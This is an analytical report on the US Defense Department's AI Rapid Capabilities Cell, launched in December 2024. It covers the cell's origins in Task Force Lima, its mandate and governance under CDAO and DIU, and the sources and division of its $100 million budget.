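# The Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell: its founding in December 2024, its mandate and its budget

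## Task Force Lima and the Pentagon's study of generative AI, August 2023 to December 2024

On 11 December 2024, the US Department of Defense announced the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell (AI RCC), a small unit meant to speed up the military's adoption of generative and frontier AI. The department's central AI office ran it in partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit, and the cell started with about $100 million. It replaced Task Force Lima, a study group that closed the same day after spending sixteen months finding out what the Pentagon wanted from the technology.

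Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Its best-known form is the large language model, a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and writes answers to whatever a user types. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such programs famous. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

### The two offices

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon's central AI office. The abbreviation also refers to the official who heads it. The department announced the office in late 2021 and, as DefenseScoop reported, created it by merging several older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service. The office writes department-wide policy on data and AI and provides shared software and infrastructure.

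The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) brings commercial technology companies into defence work. Secretary of Defense Ash Carter founded it in 2015. In *Outpacing China*, his prepared testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, DIU director Douglas Beck (2024) counted 450 prototype contracts worth $1.7 billion between June 2016 and September 2023. About seven in ten recipients were "nontraditional" contractors, meaning firms from outside the usual defence industry.

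DIU's place in the hierarchy is easy to state. It had reported directly to the Secretary of Defense since April 2023, and Congress wrote that arrangement into the defence act for fiscal 2024. For CDAO the record conflicts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025. Yet under the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), in force from 18 November 2024, the officer reported directly to the Secretary. The directive probably gives the formal line and the research service the working one, since DefenseScoop also describes the office as under the direct purview of Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary at the time. In either case the two offices were peers. Beck and Plumb (2025), in *DIU and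 CDAO*, called them the department's two newest Principal Staff Assistants, a rank for officials who each drive one functional area for the whole department. (Radha Plumb headed CDAO by mid-2024, after Craig Martell.)

### Hicks's memorandum

Hicks announced the task force to senior Pentagon leaders on 10 August 2023 in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its job was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the use of generative AI across the department. She set five objectives:

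- to accelerate promising generative AI projects and joint solutions;
- to bring scattered research and development efforts into one community of practice;
- to evaluate solutions across everything an armed force has to change when it takes up a new tool, from doctrine and training to facilities and policy;
- to educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use;
- to coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

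CDAO chaired the task force through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate. Hicks named five partners: the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, for acquisition and sustainment, and for intelligence and security, and the Chief Information Officer. In its launch statement, CDAO also listed the Joint Staff, the armed services and the intelligence community as participants. The mission commander was Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, a supply officer with a degree in mechanical engineering.

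Task Force Lima was an advisory body that could draft guidance and recommend policy but had no authority to publish rules of its own, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases* (November 2023). Hicks gave it 18 months so that it would not "start studying this problem forever", Lugo said at CSIS's event *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). He also said that it was named Lima, the radio-alphabet word for L, because the early planning had dealt mostly with large language models. The planners widened the subject to generative AI before Hicks signed the charter but kept the name.

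### How the task force worked

Lugo divided the work into three lines of effort, which he called learn, accelerate and guide. The first began with a portal where anyone in the department could propose a use for generative AI. Junior enlisted personnel and Strategic Command both submitted proposals. There were about 180 proposals in November 2023 and nearly 230 by March 2024.

In Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024), Lugo estimated that people were simply asking for a chatbot in roughly 60% of the cases. Others wanted software to summarise their email, and he used this example to illustrate the risk that a summary could leave out a message ordering someone to a meeting with their boss. Hicks gave more military examples, such as faster analysis of battle damage. She also told reporters in November 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models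 were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles for AI.

Task Force Lima had a core team of only about 15 people. Close to 500 contacts elsewhere helped on the side or just followed its work. DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023) described the task force's request for information and a "challenge day" at which officials asked companies and universities for help with gaps in the technology. One gap was hallucination, in which a language model states invented facts as if they were true. The task force received more than 120 responses.

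The task force had to set acceptability criteria for each use or group of uses, and a matching scale of maturity for the models. A model was mature enough for a given job if it could meet the criteria for that job. Lugo compared the criteria to road conditions for self-driving cars, where a vehicle may be good enough for one kind of road but not another.

The accelerate line gave users tools to try, mainly in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which CDAO ran every 90 days with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a function. In the ninth experiment, in March 2024, logistics staff at several commands had to recommend quickly how to move supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that displayed its sources, and the rest did not. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, said afterwards that such tools were proving valuable for finding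 information and for writing first drafts that a human then corrected. He gave no scores for the two groups, so the test is evidence that officers liked the tools but provides little evidence of how much better their plans were.

Lugo also wanted "sandboxes", closed computing environments where staff could try approved models on real departmental data. He described the outside world as the wild, the department as a zoo and the sandboxes as cages inside it. He admitted at CSIS that users wanted the newest models, which were in the wild. He saw no sense in building rival models when a handful of companies already did so at a cost he put at half a billion dollars. In February 2024 GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon* reported that a sandbox would open within 30 days. In April, in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for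 generative AI experimentation*, Lugo said only that it would open "soon", and in December Plumb was promising sandboxes for January 2025.

The work under the guide heading included interim guidance for the whole department. Its two main points were that existing rules on data and networks still applied and that a human remained accountable for anything produced with the help of a model. Any service could set stricter rules, and the Space Force temporarily stopped its members from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT. Lugo later said the guidance was issued within 30 days of the task force's creation, but in late September 2023 he was still describing it as forthcoming. DefenseScoop reported its contents on 9 November.

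By the time Task Force Lima ended, according to Plumb in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, it had analysed "hundreds of AI workflows and tasks" and sorted them into 15 areas of use, some for warfighting and some for running the department. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took these 15 areas as its agenda.

### What the task force found

The task force submitted a detailed report, but the department released only the executive summary, according to Plumb's remarks to reporters in AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. CDAO's three-page *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* contains no results from individual pilots, no costs, and no explanation of how the task force got from hundreds of proposals to 15 areas, so outsiders cannot check the group's conclusions.

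The paper's first finding concerned pilots, which are limited trials of a tool with real users. It described widespread opportunities in both operations and administration, and presented pilots as the necessary first step. But units running them had already met "substantial challenges", above all when they tried to move from trials to wide use.

Some of the difficulties were technical. The summary lists hallucinations, security vulnerabilities, the lack of any clear explanation for a model's output, and a shortage of good methods for testing models. CDAO advised leaders to go ahead with generative AI despite these problems, but only where it suits the task, and advised users to understand its limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety or security.

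Many of the pilots also depended on unusually knowledgeable leaders who could work with commercial developers. Most units do not have such a leader, so the pilots would be hard to expand. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power.

The last finding was that the Pentagon's own rules were poorly suited to generative AI. Its purchasing procedures were developed for hardware, which an armed service can specify, test, buy and then maintain for years, whereas a generative model changes every few months and needs testing for as long as it is in use. Software also needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it may run on a government network, and CDAO judged that the threats specific to generative AI were changing too fast for that security approval process to keep up.

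### The recommendations and who was to carry them out

CDAO recommended that the department keep running pilots quickly and remove the obstacles to them. It said the pilots needed provisional security approvals for language models at the main cloud providers, test teams working inside them, licences for frontier models, and plain-language training for users. It advised the department to buy commercial products and reserve its own research money for military tasks that those products could not handle. It also recommended expanding the best pilots by simplifying policies, improving general knowledge of AI across the force and obtaining far more computing power, starting by telling suppliers how much classified cloud capacity the department expected to need.

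The summary then breaks the follow-up into eight tasks. CDAO has primary responsibility for every one of them, with other offices in support.

| Task | Supporting offices |
|---|---|
| Experimental environments and exercises for pilots | DIU, combatant commands |
| Tracking and adopting new models and testing methods | Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Security standards with other agencies, and affordable solutions for small vendors | Chief Information Officer; acquisition, policy and intelligence offices |
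| Research on classification problems, and wider access to secure in-house chatbots | Chief Information Officer; intelligence office |
| An acquisition strategy for generative AI | DIU, Chief Information Officer |
| Common guidelines and policies | Policy office |
| A faster ATO process, with approvals valid across the department | Chief Information Officer |
| Exchange of knowledge and a continuing community of practice | Military departments |

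The classification problem in the fourth row arises partly because pieces of information that are harmless separately can become secret once a model combines them. The chatbots are NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, experimental systems that CDAO wanted to expand so that staff would stop using commercial ones for official business.

CDAO called this arrangement a "federation" of the work across offices, but that overstates how widely the work was shared, since one office led all eight tasks. The summary lists DIU twice, for pilots and for buying, both of which are close to what the cell later did. The summary does not propose a new unit. The department's leaders added that decision, and Plumb presented the cell as the way to carry out the recommendations.

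### When the task force closed, and on whose advice

Accounts of the task force's lifespan give 18, 12 and 16 months because they measure different things. Hicks's limit of 18 months would have run out in February 2025. The study itself took about a year. DiNardo (2024) reported in *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'* on 16 July 2024 that the report was due in August. That timing fits Plumb's remark in Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* that "within 12 months" the group had recommendations concrete enough to act on. The task force formally closed on 11 December 2024, 16 months after the memorandum and two months before the limit.

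DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* reported in late October 2024 that Pentagon spokespeople had not granted an interview with the task force since August. They also would not say directly whether the final report was finished, or whether the group would dissolve in February or turn into something else, a question Lugo had left open in April. A spokesperson said that the department had always expected the work to take 12 to 18 months, and that CDAO was reviewing the findings against President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, which had come out the day before. The published summary cites that memorandum at length, so CDAO must have revised at least this part of the text after the August due date.

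The summary reads "CDAO recommends the sunset of Task Force Lima as an independent unit". The trade outlet MeriTalk, describing the summary, attributed the recommendation to Deputy Secretary Hicks, but the summary is the better authority. Hicks had chartered the task force and presumably had to agree to close it.

### The agreement between CDAO and DIU

By then the two offices that would share the cell had a formal partnership. Plumb and Beck signed a memorandum of agreement on 4 June 2024 at DIU's headquarters in Mountain View, California, while the task force was still writing its report. The announcement by DIU (2024) listed four areas of cooperation: bringing commercial AI into wide use in the department; developing and fielding autonomous systems faster; experimenting with digital tools for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the effort to connect the data and decisions of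 all the services; and working on department-wide policy for AI, autonomy and digital technology. The announcement did not mention generative AI or a joint unit.

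## The announcement of 11 December 2024: the cell's mandate and the roles of the two offices

On Wednesday 11 December 2024, six months after she and Beck signed that agreement, Plumb told reporters at the Pentagon that Task Force Lima was closing. She said a joint unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, would carry out the task force's recommendations. Officials pronounce the cell's abbreviation "arc". The department published a press release, a fact sheet and the task force's executive summary the same day.

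### The mission and the reasons for it

The Department of Defense's official release, *CDAO and DIU Launch New Effort Focused on Accelerating DOD Adoption* (2024), states that the cell's task was to "accelerate and scale the deployment of cutting-edge AI-enabled tools" throughout the department, expressly including frontier models. At the Pentagon, scaling a tool means taking it from a few trial users to everyone who needs it. The pilots that Task Force Lima examined had run into trouble at that stage.

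DefenseScoop reported that Plumb also gave the cell the job of defining what the department needed to support the tools, including computing power, environments for developers, and data in a form that AI systems can use.

She cited foreign competition as the reason to hurry. Clark's news story for the department, *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, quoted her as saying that AI adoption by "adversaries like China, Russia, Iran and North Korea" was accelerating and posed a significant risk to national security. The press accounts of the briefing include no example or figure to support this. She also grouped China, which has a large AI industry, with three countries that are far behind it.

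Her other reason was that American companies led the field. This explains the method better than the hurry, because if the best models are commercial products, the department's job is to buy them and adapt them well. Plumb said the country's lasting advantage came from combining commercial innovation with the department's ability to use it in its missions. Task Force Lima had just reported that this ability was weak.

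### The 15 areas of use

The department listed 15 areas for pilots, all of them from Task Force Lima's work:

- Eight are in warfighting: command and control, including support for decisions; the planning of operations; logistics; developing and testing weapons; uncrewed vehicles and other autonomous systems; intelligence; information operations; and cyber operations.
- Seven are in enterprise management, meaning the running of the department: finance; personnel; supply chains and department-wide logistics; the handling of health care information; legal work and compliance; purchasing; and software development together with cyber security.

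The listed areas cover most of what a large military organisation does, so the list ruled out very little. Logistics and cyber work appear in both groups. The department did not rank the areas in the release by value or risk, although a wrong figure in an operational plan can get people killed, while a bad first draft of a personnel form wastes a few minutes. The real choice came with the first four pilots, which CDAO divided equally between warfighting and management.

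### From a trial to a purchase

AFCEA quoted Plumb's outline of how the cell would handle a new technology:

1. Find it and test it through quick experiments and prototypes.
2. Judge whether it worked, whether the intended users really used it, and whether the department could expand it and keep it running.
3. If the results justify it, pass it to an established purchasing route.

The eventual buyer could be CDAO, a military department, a combatant command or the office in charge of a particular function. The pilots would run in 90-day increments with the commands, partly through the Global Information Dominance Experiments that Task Force Lima had used.

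A hypothetical logistics tool illustrates the sequence. Plumb named logistics as a promising field because the right equipment has to be in the right place around the clock and all over the world. Suppose a company offers a language model that reads stock reports and drafts resupply plans. The cell gives it to planners at Indo-Pacific Command for 90 days, and they compare its drafts with plans they write by hand. The cell then counts the mistakes in quantities and routes, checks how many planners still use the tool in the last week, and works out the cost of running it on classified networks for several thousand people. If the results are good, the Army might buy the tool with its own money. If correcting the drafts takes planners longer than writing their own, the cell drops the tool or sends it back for another 90 days.

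CDAO and DIU had already made this kind of hand-over twice. CDAO (2024), reporting on an industry day that the two offices held six days before the announcement, described a translation platform from the Californian company LILT that DIU had tested as a prototype. LILT had added military vocabulary for translating foreign technical documents, and a CDAO contract then extended the platform to hundreds of users in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The second product, GigEagle, matches people with particular skills to urgent jobs. It had more than 4,000 active users when CDAO funded a $5 million production contract.

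Translation was an easy case because buyers were already waiting. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon’s AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition*, Plumb discussed what was apparently the same translation service, which DIU had found. Its users were already budgeting for it a few years ahead, and she did not want to make them wait two years. Many prototypes have no such customer. Beck later testified to Congress that DIU had awarded 81 new prototype contracts in fiscal 2024 and moved 13 commercial products on to wider use, for a cumulative transition rate of 56%.

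The cell was to make its purchases under Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories), a new CDAO approach in which the government owns the collections of data, contractors operate them, and companies build applications on top. Beck and Plumb wrote that they expected suppliers to provide open programming interfaces and to deliver each AI model with data for testing it. They also wanted to avoid difficulty getting the department's own data out of a supplier's platform. Being able to change suppliers was important because the cell's models had a useful life of months.

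### Why Plumb gave no deployment date

Reporters asked when tools from the cell would reach ordinary users. Plumb said she could not say because it depended on how well the technology performed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments*. This was consistent with her process, in which a tool moves on when it passes its tests, and it meant that the department had set no deadline for the cell to deliver tools to these users.

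Plumb cited Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the data-sharing effort named in the June agreement, as a guide to how fast the work could go. Hicks had challenged CDAO and its partners to give the combatant commands a working system, and Plumb said they had reached a "minimum viable capability", the smallest version that does a useful job, in about nine to 12 months.

The comparison is an encouraging sign of the office's energy but a weak basis for a forecast. Breaking Defense's *GIDE goes wide* (2024) reported that in July 2024 CDAO was still recruiting hundreds of companies to take CJADC2 beyond that minimum. Engineers can also check fairly directly whether data has reached the right headquarters, whereas a language model's answer can arrive on time and read well but still be wrong, and finding out how often that happens is slow. On the CJADC2 schedule, the cell would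 have had something usable between September and December 2025, but AFCEA's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production* reported that it expected to start building prototypes only in the middle of that year.

### Who did what

CDAO housed and managed the cell, and DIU helped carry out the work. In *Pentagon rolls out new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, Munoz reported for the defence publisher Janes that Plumb called DIU "the front door to engaging with companies of all sizes". In July, she had told Defense One (2024) that the agreement with DIU would create a "clear front door" for companies. Companies could in fact approach either office. They could send a written proposal to DIU's Commercial Solutions Openings, its standing route for commercial offers, or a pitch video to CDAO's Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace. DIU received 2,436 commercial proposals in fiscal 2024.

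In the release, Beck explained why DIU wanted to work with CDAO. Together the two offices could build in "the standards, policy, and requirements from the beginning", which he expected to make scaling faster and more reliable. DIU knew how to find companies and run prototypes, and CDAO controlled much of the shared infrastructure and policy that a prototype needs to be used more widely.

Beck and Plumb gave an example from before the cell existed. The Navy's mine-hunting underwater drones used image-recognition software that raised false alarms whenever the drones moved to new waters. A commercial developer would have retrained the model and sent out an update, but the Navy had to fly hard drives around, and each update took six months. DIU, CDAO and the Navy ran a competition for commercial tools to manage retraining and updates, and in an exercise the new tools helped cut the time to a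 few days. The software was ordinary machine learning, so the example offers little evidence about generative AI, but it is good evidence that DIU and CDAO could remove a bottleneck by working together.

A week after the launch, Plumb told DefenseScoop that the cell would report directly to the head of CDAO. She wanted a small core team to run the pilots and another team to expand the successful ones. The cell still had no named director, though CDAO was in the final stages with a candidate DIU had recommended. On 21 January 2025 Beck and Plumb described a more influential role for DIU than the release had suggested. They wrote that DIU would supply the cell's leadership and that its director would chair the governing board jointly with the CDAO.

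It also gave the cell's director two sources of authority, the head of CDAO and a board with two chairs. The public documents do not specify what would happen if the chairs disagreed, what DIU's share of the money was, or who could stop a pilot that was going badly. The last omission matters most, because the process depends on someone deciding whether a tool has performed well enough to be expanded.

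### The cell and the task force compared

| | Task Force Lima | AI Rapid Capabilities Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Study generative AI and recommend how to use it | Test generative and frontier AI and bring it into wide use |
| Output | Interim guidance, a report and 15 areas of use | Pilots, tested tools and requirements for infrastructure |
| Money | No budget in the published summary | About $100 million to start |
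| Power to buy | Advisory role | "Initial procurements", in Plumb's words |
| Partners | Four under secretaries and the Chief Information Officer | DIU, with combatant commands and other users in the pilots |
| Lifespan | Limit of 18 months, closed after 16 | No end date announced |

The largest change was the cell's power to buy. Plumb told Federal News Network that the task force's work on processes, uses and customers had made a cell with that power possible.

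The cell differed less from Task Force Lima than the table suggests, since the task force had also given users tools. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, Jon Elliott, the cell's deputy director in early 2025, called it the "natural evolution" of the task force, with larger pilots and targeted investments. He wanted to learn what happens when hundreds or thousands of people use generative AI all the time, which the task force's trials were too small to show.

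The cell inherited the task force's areas of use, its documents and a community of practice, which Lugo said had more than 800 members in the department, universities and industry. Plumb said some of the task force's leaders would join the cell and others would work on other CDAO projects. Lugo moved to another initiative, which a spokesperson declined to name. He told GovCIO Media & Research that the task force's main lesson was to keep a human in the loop, because generative AI is not "fire and forget" technology.

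How long the cell was meant to last is less clear. AFCEA's headline called it "more permanent" than the task force. But Plumb said of CDAO's two accelerator cells, this one and another for command and control, that "they should work themselves out of a business", meaning that they would hand finished products to the office's permanent platforms. She gave no date for that either.

### The safeguards and the argument about brakes

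Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024) described the December decision as a judgement that the department now had enough guardrails to embrace generative AI "wholesale". Plumb was more careful, telling reporters that companies were making their models more reliable but that the department needed its own reliability standards, and that the level required would depend on the use. She used "reliability" to mean that a model does what its users want and nothing they don't want.

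The pilots were supposed to establish this through testing. CDAO also released a generative AI version of its responsible AI toolkit on the day of the launch. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it contains assessments and tools that help project leaders apply the department's guidance on generative AI. For security, Plumb pointed to the ATO process and to systems that control users' identities and access. She added that the pilots would have to work out how to combine commercial models with classified data, and that the risks differed between health records, cyber operations and autonomous systems.

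She called this a "better brakes make faster trains" approach: a commander who trusts the tests can approve a tool sooner, just as a driver who trusts the brakes can run a train faster. The idea has some support. Task Force Lima had listed poor testing methods among the limits on generative AI, so better methods should remove a cause of delay. Tools that made it easier to correct a faulty model also saved the Navy's mine-hunters months. Beck and Plumb also claimed that companies that followed DIU's guidelines for responsible AI, a core part of the original toolkit, later did better in their private business. This is weak evidence because they named no company and gave no figures.

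The ATO does not fit the argument well. CDAO had already judged this approval process too slow for generative AI, and the department was trying to streamline it. A slow, outdated approval process is a poor safeguard. Removing steps would speed up the cell, but it would improve safety only if the remaining checks were better targeted.

Under Plumb's reorganisation the cell took in CDAO's work on AI assurance and testing, so a unit meant to move fast would be testing its own pilots. The task force had recommended this with good reason, because testers who work within a project find faults early, when they are easier to fix. The cell also had relevant expertise, since Elliott had earlier run CDAO's assurance and assessment work, according to his official CDAO biography, *Jonathan Elliott*. But testers inside the cell answer to managers who want the pilots to succeed. A CDAO (2025) organisation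 chart dated 13 February shows a separate deputy for acquisition and assurance, so some of the checking may have stayed outside the cell.

Plumb's argument is right about what good testing can do, but she said less about whether the cell already had such testing. The accounts of the briefing contain no pass mark for any of the 15 areas, and she admitted that the cell would have to use the pilots themselves to create the "pathways" to reliable performance. In December 2024, the cell therefore still had to develop the testing on which her argument relied.

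### Six weeks before a new administration

The announcement came less than six weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. Breaking Defense noted that if Task Force Lima had used its full 18 months, its recommendations would have arrived after President Biden's appointees had left. By finishing early, the task force gave the officials who had commissioned the study time to act on it, although they would not be in office to run the resulting cell.

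"We can't lose time during a baton pass between administrations", Plumb told DefenseScoop. She expected her reorganisation of CDAO, which included the cell, to take full effect by 6 January. Her deputy, Margie Palmieri, would then act as head until the new administration chose one. Plumb told reporters that the incoming team and both parties in Congress supported the work. Trump and his advisers had publicly attacked the Pentagon for adopting new technology too slowly, which gave her some reason to expect more military AI, though not necessarily this cell. Beck and Plumb published their account of the cell's governing board on the day after the inauguration, and still described the cell as something the two offices were "working together to stand up".

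## The $100 million: its source, its division and its size

The $100 million that Plumb announced for the cell came from the department's research budgets for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. AFCEA reported that she described it as an initial investment. She divided it into four parts:

| Part | Amount | Timetable given in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research awards to small businesses | $40 million | Mid-January 2025 |
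| Four pilots of frontier models | $35 million | "Immediately", in 90-day increments |
| Computing and sandboxes | $20 million | Two sandboxes in mid-January 2025, two more by summer |
| Trials with users | $5 million | During CDAO's regular experiments |
| Total | $100 million | |

The $100 million total is a fifth of what Lugo thought a company spent to build one leading model. The cell could not have trained its own frontier model for that money, and Plumb did not propose that it try.

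### What each part was to buy

The $40 million for small companies was to go through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, in which federal agencies pay small firms to develop technology that the agencies may later buy. When Plumb announced the cell, she told reporters that CDAO already had about 400 initial applications and was still choosing among them, according to Breaking Defense. Some companies proposed to adapt commercial products to health care or financial management, and others offered software for autonomous systems.

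An equal split would have given each applicant $100,000, enough for a short study. If awards had averaged $1 million, 40 of the 400 companies that applied would have received one. The department wanted applications "ready to be scaled as quickly as possible", a phrase quoted in Zafar's *Pentagon Earmarks $100 Million To Develop AI Pilot Projects*. That aim favours fewer, larger awards.

The four pilots had an average of $8.75 million each. A pilot that began on the day of the announcement would have finished its first 90-day increment on 11 March 2025, and CDAO could then have stopped it, changed it or paid for another round. Ninety days is long enough to learn whether staff keep using a tool, but it may be too short to catch a rare, serious error in an operational plan.

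In the department's news story, Clark called the pilots the first major effort to deploy leading-edge AI to support warfighters in real time. Whether they were the first depends on what counts as major, since logistics staff had already tried a generative AI tool in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) that March. Plumb also said that CDAO and DIU would open further pilots "in the near future", but the $35 million was for the first four.

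The $20 million for computing was to pay for the sandboxes that Lugo had been promising since February 2024. CDAO planned to get four through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion cloud computing contract that the department divides among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Each company would host one sandbox, at an average cost of $5 million. Developers could use frontier models and programming tools there, and could fine-tune the models (train them further on specialised data).

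Using all four providers kept CDAO from depending on one company's cloud and the models available on it, but it also meant setting up and securing four environments. Task Force Lima had found that even the best pilot projects were short of computing power. The $20 million, less than $7 for each of the department's roughly three million people, could relieve that shortage only for tests.

The last $5 million was for trials in GIDE, where staff at the combatant commands would try frontier models and immediately tell the developers what was wrong with them. Breaking Defense reported that the most successful tools would go straight into use. That would be faster than Plumb's three-step process, which called for an assessment before any wider use.

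### The other sums on the fact sheet

The fact sheet that the department published with the announcement also listed money that was not part of the cell's $100 million. It included $60 million for CDAO's other work: $20 million for preparing data with Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models; $10 million for testing tools; $25 million for business software; and $5 million for translation. It also covered much larger contracts with Palantir, which sells data analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and the software to control them.

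Readers could easily mix up the two sets of figures because they appeared on one sheet and several amounts were the same. The sandboxes and the Scale AI work each cost $20 million, and the user trials and the translation work each cost $5 million. The $25 million for business software also equals the combined cost of the sandboxes and user trials. A reader who added everything up would have reached $160 million before counting Palantir and Anduril.

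In another mistake, the news aggregator Particle News assigned $75 million to the pilots, instead of the correct $35 million, and a further $40 million to small businesses. Those two items alone exceed the $100 million total, and the sandboxes and user trials would bring the sum to $140 million. Zafar had correctly listed the pilots and the small business awards separately and given $75 million as their subtotal. The Particle News writer probably misread a subtotal like that one and counted the small business money twice.

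It is less certain whether the small business awards belonged to the cell. Breaking Defense counted them as part of the cell's funding. Clark first described the pilots, sandboxes and experiments as the cell's work, then wrote that Plumb had "additionally" announced $40 million in awards by CDAO. The two accounts are consistent if the awards were part of the launch but CDAO managed them separately, in which case the cell itself had $60 million to direct.

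### How a unit founded in December 2024 could spend fiscal 2024 money

The US government's fiscal year 2024 ended on 30 September 2024, ten weeks before the announcement. The cell could still use that year's money because all of it came from congressional appropriations for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), which stay available after the year they are named for.

Breaking Defense, citing Plumb, reported that the period extends up to three years past the end of that year. That is too long for new contracts. Congress normally makes RDT&E money available for two fiscal years, the named year and the next. After that, an agency has five more years to pay bills on contracts it has already signed, but it cannot start new work with the money. Procurement money, which buys finished equipment, is usually available for three years, so either Plumb or the reporter may have confused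 the two kinds of money.

Under the two-year rule, CDAO had to commit its fiscal 2024 share by 30 September 2025, less than ten months after the launch. That left time for three 90-day increments and about three more weeks. If the three-year version were right, the deadline would have been September 2027. CDAO had until 30 September 2026 to commit the fiscal 2025 share.

The second share had a different problem, because fiscal 2025 had begun on 1 October 2024 without a full-year defence budget. The government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate but generally forbids them to start projects that had no funding the year before. The resolution was due to expire on 20 December, nine days after the announcement.

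CDAO could therefore count on only part of its fiscal 2025 money at first, and only for work under a budget line that had money in fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2024 funds did not have these limits, which is probably why Plumb could promise pilots "immediately" and small business awards in January, although Congress did not settle the full-year amounts until March. She did not give separate totals for the two years, so the share that had to wait is unknown.

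### Whether the money was new

Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defence budget in March 2024, and the Department of Defense submitted its fiscal 2025 request the same month. The cell did not exist until December, so neither budget could have contained money for it by name. The department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), the comptroller's list of research budget lines, has no line for the cell either.

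Officials therefore almost certainly drew the $100 million from money that the department already had or expected to get. This fits Janes's report that they had "set aside" the sum. The announcement did not identify the budget lines the money came from or the work that would get less as a result.

Officials may spend money from an existing budget line on a new project that serves the line's purpose, but they need Congress's approval to move a large amount from one line to another. For fiscal 2026, guidance published by the Senate Appropriations Committee put the threshold for such transfers at $15 million. If the limit was similar in 2024, a single transfer of $35 million for the pilots would have needed approval, and CDAO would have had good reason to pay for them from lines it already controlled.

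The small business share was probably even less of an addition. Federal law requires agencies with large budgets for outside research to spend at least 3.2% of those budgets through SBIR. In the R-1, the SBIR line for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which includes CDAO, shows $257.8 million spent or committed in fiscal 2024 but nothing in the columns for 2025 and 2026. The following year's edition, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), issued under the department's secondary name, the Department of War, shows $236.7 million for fiscal 2025 and again nothing for later years. This is the expected pattern if the department collects the required percentage from its other research lines during the year.

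On this evidence, the $40 million was very likely part of what the department had to give small firms anyway. It would have been about a sixth of the Office of the Secretary's SBIR money for one year. CDAO's decision sent the money to companies working on generative AI when it might otherwise have gone to companies in other fields, but it did not increase the department's total spending on research by small businesses.

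### The sum beside CDAO's other budget lines

The cell's $100 million was 34 cents of every $1,000 the department received for research, development, test and evaluation in fiscal 2024 and 2025, which came to about $291 billion. The cell's partner, the Defense Innovation Unit, had three research budget lines of its own that totalled about $921 million in fiscal 2024 alone.

The $100 million was a substantial sum for CDAO. Four lines in the R-1 have either the office's name or Alpha-1 in their titles. Alpha-1 is a programme that provides shared AI tools and services for the department. Together the four lines had about $898 million over the two years. The cell's package equalled a ninth of that, or about 7% without the small business awards. CDAO also had a part in other lines, such as the one for joint command and control, so the package's actual share of the office's funding was smaller.

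One of the four lines, for responsible AI, bears on Plumb's argument about brakes and trains. According to *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary by the federal budget and contract tracking service HigherGov, the line supported the toolkit that CDAO released with the cell and a programme of adversarial testing for frontier models. It had $13 million in fiscal 2024 and $9.3 million in fiscal 2025. The first four pilots had more than one and a half times that total. The department requested nothing for the line in 2026, when it was moving responsible AI work to other lines. The pilots also had testing built into them, so this comparison does not cover all spending on safety.

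Alpha-1 is the line closest to the cell's purpose. Its budget of about $53 million in each of the two years was too small to have easily supplied the cell's $60 million for pilots, computing and user trials, since that would have taken more than half of it. Some of the money probably came from CDAO's much larger demonstration and validation line. The two R-1 tables give these figures, rounded here, in millions of dollars:

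| Fiscal year | Alpha-1 | CDAO demonstration and validation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 52.9 | 340.9 |
| 2025, enacted | 53.3 | 383.0 |
| 2025, actual | 48.5 | 330.3 |
| 2026, requested | 582.6 | 9.2 |
| 2026, total after Congress acted | 645.9 | 14.1 |
| 2027, requested | 1,469.8 | 11.2 |

The request for 2026 was almost 11 times what Alpha-1 had received in 2025, but not all of this was growth. The department was clearly rearranging its accounts as well as asking for more. In the same request, the demonstration and validation line lost $374 million, and a new line for enterprise software platforms opened with $403 million. The tables do not show which projects moved where.

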